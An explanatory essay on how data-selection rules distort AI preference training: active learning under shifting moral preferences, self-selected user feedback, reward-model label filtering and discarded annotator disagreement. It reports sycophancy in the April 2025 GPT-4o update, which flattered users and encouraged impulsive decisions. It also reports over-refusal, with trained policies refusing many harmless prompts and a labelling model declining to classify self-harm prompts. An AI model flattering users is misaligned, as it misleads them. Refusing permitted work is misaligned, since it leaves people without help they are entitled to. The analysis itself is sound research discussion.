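A rule that uses earlier answers to pick the next question can go wrong when people change their minds. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) simulates people who choose between two cases, such as two patients who need the same kidney. Each case has between 3 and 15 features, such as years on the waiting list and number of elderly dependants. Each simulated person gives the features personal weights, adds them up and picks the case with the higher total. The weights change after 10, 20 or 30 questions.

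Two active rules were tested against random questions: BALD, and a rule that picks the pair closest to the current model's dividing line between the two choices. Questions picked by either rule led to better predictions of the person's choices than random questions did, until the weights changed. With five features, BALD was ahead again within about 20 questions, even when the new weights were unrelated to the old ones. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both active rules did about as well as random questions or worse for the rest of the 50-question session.

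The reason is that the model fits all the answers, old and new. After 30 old answers and 10 new ones, three quarters of the data describe preferences the person no longer has. Random questions have this problem too, but they keep covering every feature, whereas an active rule chooses questions using the outdated model. Suppose the early answers suggest that a person gives a year of waiting twice the weight of a dependant and ignores everything else. The rule then selects close calls, such as one extra year of waiting against two extra dependants. If the person now cares most about how many years of life a transplant would add, these questions reveal the change only when the two patients also happen to differ on that. With more features, there are more ways to miss the change.

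Real people's moral preferences do shift. Keswani and colleagues cite a study in which people compared kidney patients in ten daily sessions of 60 questions. Many participants weighted the patients' features noticeably differently from one session to the next. On some repeated questions, participants departed from their usual answer 10 to 18 percent of the time. But Keswani and colleagues found the loss of accuracy in simulations, not by putting adaptive questions to real people. They also used a separate model for each person, learned from at most 50 answers, so a language model trained on thousands of people's labels wouldn't necessarily lose accuracy in the same way.

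In the simulations, active selection also helped little when the model had the wrong form. If the person followed if-then rules that a weighted sum couldn't reproduce, and there were few features, actively selected questions did no better than random ones and sometimes did worse.

One remedy is to drop the earliest answers or give recent ones more weight. This helps if preferences have changed but wastes good labels if they haven't, so the developer needs a way to tell whether they have. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that repeated observations can distinguish disagreement between people from change within one person. If someone answers ten old questions again and changes five answers, their preferences have likely shifted, because ordinary inconsistency would change only one or two.

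Another check is to ask some questions at random throughout. If 10 of each person's 50 questions are random, that is too few to measure the model's accuracy for one person, since the standard error would be about 13 percentage points at 80 percent accuracy. But 1,000 people would give 10,000 random answers to compare with the model's predictions, enough to show whether the predictions were getting worse over time or for particular groups.

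### People who choose to respond

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company began rolling it back three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

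OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that in combination they may have contributed to the sycophancy. It believed the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

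The episode is good evidence that user feedback can reward the wrong behaviour, but not that self-selection was the cause. OpenAI did not say that the users who click differ from those who don't, or report how sycophantic the model would have been without the new signal. People in general may enjoy flattery in the moment, in which case a representative sample would reward it too.

Self-selection could still have a large effect. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people receive a flattering answer, and 400 like it while 600 dislike it. If 5 percent of those who like it click thumbs-up and 2 percent of those who dislike it click thumbs-down, the developer gets 20 positive clicks and 12 negative ones. About 63 percent of the feedback is positive, although 60 percent of users disliked the answer. Increasing the number of users to a million would make this result look more certain without changing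 the percentage.

The tests before release had a similar weakness. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users, and the results looked good on measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences and usage. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy.

Inviting a random sample of users to rate answers would reduce self-selection, although many would ignore the invitation. Asking some of them again a week later would address the other possible cause, that what pleases people immediately can differ from what they value afterwards. OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also added sycophancy tests to its release process that don't rely on users to notice the problem.

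Chatbot Arena's raters also choose to take part, and they usually write their own prompts. Movva and colleagues found that answers that refused a request were 31 percentage points less likely to win there, after accounting for length. In HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset for training helpful and harmless assistants, answers that engaged with violent or illegal requests were 14 points less likely to win. Flippant jokes helped on Chatbot Arena and Reddit but hurt in HH-RLHF. Reddit users favoured answers that took a critical stance, while annotators in Community Alignment did not.

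A developer who combines these datasets may strengthen whichever preference has more comparisons. But the conflicts can't be attributed only to who answered, because the prompts, responses and instructions also differed. Quotas for labellers would fix only the part of the conflicts that comes from who the labellers are. Community Alignment includes samples of 2,215 people in total from all five countries, balanced by age, gender and ethnicity.

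Developers may also select among the users who respond. *Users as Annotators* (2025) ranks users by how attentive they seem and, in one experiment, keeps the top 80 percent. The best cut-off depends on the setting, because a lenient one lets in careless choices while a strict one leaves too little data. Attentive users may also have different preferences from other users. For example, people who read quickly may prefer short answers, so removing them could make the model wordier.

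### Labels that survive a filter

Keeping only the labels a reward model agrees with removes correct labels along with wrong ones. Suppose the model disagrees with 20 of 100 labels, and 12 of those are wrong. The other 8 are correct and could have helped fix the model's errors, but the next reward model isn't trained on them.

These proportions are realistic. When building Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu and colleagues had people check pairs that different filters would keep or reverse. When the filter used either or both of two older reward models, people agreed with 57 to 61 percent of the reversals. Reversing those labels would therefore have improved them on average, but gone against human judgement about 40 percent of the time. Liu and colleagues report high agreement for their own filter, which uses two newer reward models, and conclude that it reduces systematic errors rather than amplifying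 them. Entrenchment therefore depends on whether the filter is right more often than the labels it overrules. Even a filter that is right more often overall may usually be wrong for a particular topic or group.

Filtering a test set in this way is riskier, because it can hide the errors the test is meant to reveal. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LEGALREWARDBENCH*, score legal answers automatically, pick pairs with a clear difference in score, and keep a pair only if a person who checks it agrees with the automatic preference. The benchmark therefore omits every pair on which the person noticed that the scorer was wrong. In a later blind check of 5 percent of the retained pairs, people agreed with one another and with the automatic labels only about 80 percent of the time.

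The best measurements of what filters remove are by topic. The filter used by Djuhera and colleagues, which combined several criteria, left much smaller shares of information-seeking and reasoning prompts than in TuluDPO, while the share of mathematics rose from 5.3 to 24.8 percent. The exact shift is uncertain because the same paper also gives different figures for TuluDPO, with 38 percent information-seeking and 17 percent mathematics instead of 48.6 and 5.3 percent. The filtered mixture was also 37 percent smaller, so the number of information-seeking pairs fell by more than half by either set of figures.

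Djuhera and colleagues restored some of the missing topics, but they didn't check whose opinions the filter had removed. A dataset can keep its original share of questions about religion while losing most of the answers that religious people preferred. To check for this, researchers would need information about the labellers and would have to compare their choices before and after filtering.

Movva and colleagues provide the clearest measurement for a single preference. They identified the Chatbot Arena pairs in which one response most clearly refused a request, usually while the other gave unsafe content. Voters had overwhelmingly chosen the unsafe response. Reversing the labels on 1,000 of these pairs raised a 3-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2 from 8.9 to 46.2 percent (guessing would give 25 percent). Its results on the other parts didn't change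 detectably.

The same correction changed how existing models ranked based on the voters' choices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 Elo points, and 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50. Movva and colleagues deliberately overruled the voters, so they were deciding what a model should do as well as correcting the data. But they could identify the preference they were overruling and count the pairs in which they did so.

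Lyu and Rahmani (2026) found in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* that even a small number of disputed safety labels can matter. They had a language model classify prompts and responses, for example by whether a prompt asks for step-by-step instructions, and used fixed rules to turn those classifications into preferences. They also had the same model judge the responses directly, and the two methods disagreed on 93 of 443 pairs.

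A 12-billion-parameter policy trained on the rule-based labels refused 40.5 percent of harmless prompts that resembled unsafe ones, compared with 45.6 percent when trained on the judge's labels. The difference in refusals of toxic prompts was too small to detect. Both methods labeled the same pairs, so the 5-point difference must come from the 93 labels on which they disagreed. Keeping only the labels on which both methods agreed would have removed those pairs, and with them much of the evidence about how cautious the policy should be. Neither method reliably identifies the right answer, so people most need to examine the disputed pairs.

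### Keeping disagreement as data

Developers often drop comparisons that labellers disagree on. *Omni-Reward* (2025), a benchmark of preferences across text, images and other media, removed 15 percent of its samples because a small group of PhD students couldn't reach a consensus. The students were applying written criteria, so at least some of their disagreement probably came from misreading the criteria. Removing disagreements about taste would be harder to defend, because they may be what a developer needs to learn about.

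*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) suggests excluding inconsistent annotators and questions whose answers depend heavily on wording, but warns that this may also discard valid information. A milder option is to give such labels less weight. The developer can also rewrite the confusing questions and ask them again, which addresses the cause but requires more labels.

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) trains a reward model for a minority group using only the group's labels that disagree with a general reward model. If the group agrees with the general model on 70 of 100 pairs, this filter keeps the other 30, so the group appears to disagree about everything. A normal agreement filter would keep the 70 instead and make the group look like everyone else. Starting from a general reward model should help preserve the shared preferences, but the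 selected labels alone misrepresent the group.

Collecting several labels on the same comparison avoids both distortions. In Community Alignment, at least ten people answered each of 2,582 prompts. If 30 percent of people hold a minority preference, a random group of ten will include at least one of them 97 percent of the time. A single label would show the minority's choice only 30 percent of the time, and a developer couldn't tell it from a mistake. Ten labels on one comparison cost as much as one label on each of ten comparisons, so a developer might collect them only for a random sample of prompts and for topics where disagreement is likely.

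The developer must also preserve differences in annotators' preferences when training the model. In Community Alignment, answers in paragraphs were 48 percentage points less likely to win than answers with bullet points, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18 percent of annotators preferred paragraphs. A single reward model would learn to favour bullet points for everyone. When the researchers let the weight on this one feature vary by annotator, their predictions of annotators' choices improved slightly.

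With only a few conversations per person, actively selecting those whose responses differed most in format improved the predictions more than choosing at random. A selection rule can therefore help recover a minority preference if the developer knows which difference to look for and keeps each person's labels separate.

Reporting the selection rule lets others check what it removed. Lyu and Rahmani record the classifications, rules and ranking behind every label, along with the reason for each exclusion. They started with 481 pairs and dropped 16, because the responses tied in 11 and no rule covered a response in the other 5. Anyone with the records can reproduce these decisions without running the language model again, though they can't tell from the records whether the model's classifications were correct.

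Reports also need to break exclusions down by topic. In a separate test on 200 prompts, Lyu and Rahmani's labelling model returned usable classifications for 96 percent. All eight failures were among the 22 harmful prompts about self-harm, where the model offered support or refused instead of classifying the request. It did not fail on 19 other self-harm prompts that only looked risky. Dropping the failed cases would have removed 36 percent of the harmful self-harm prompts and none of the other prompts. The 356 prompts behind the training pairs had no such failures, but Lyu and Rahmani had excluded responses with missing classifications before selecting those pairs, so a count taken only at the last step would have missed anything lost earlier.
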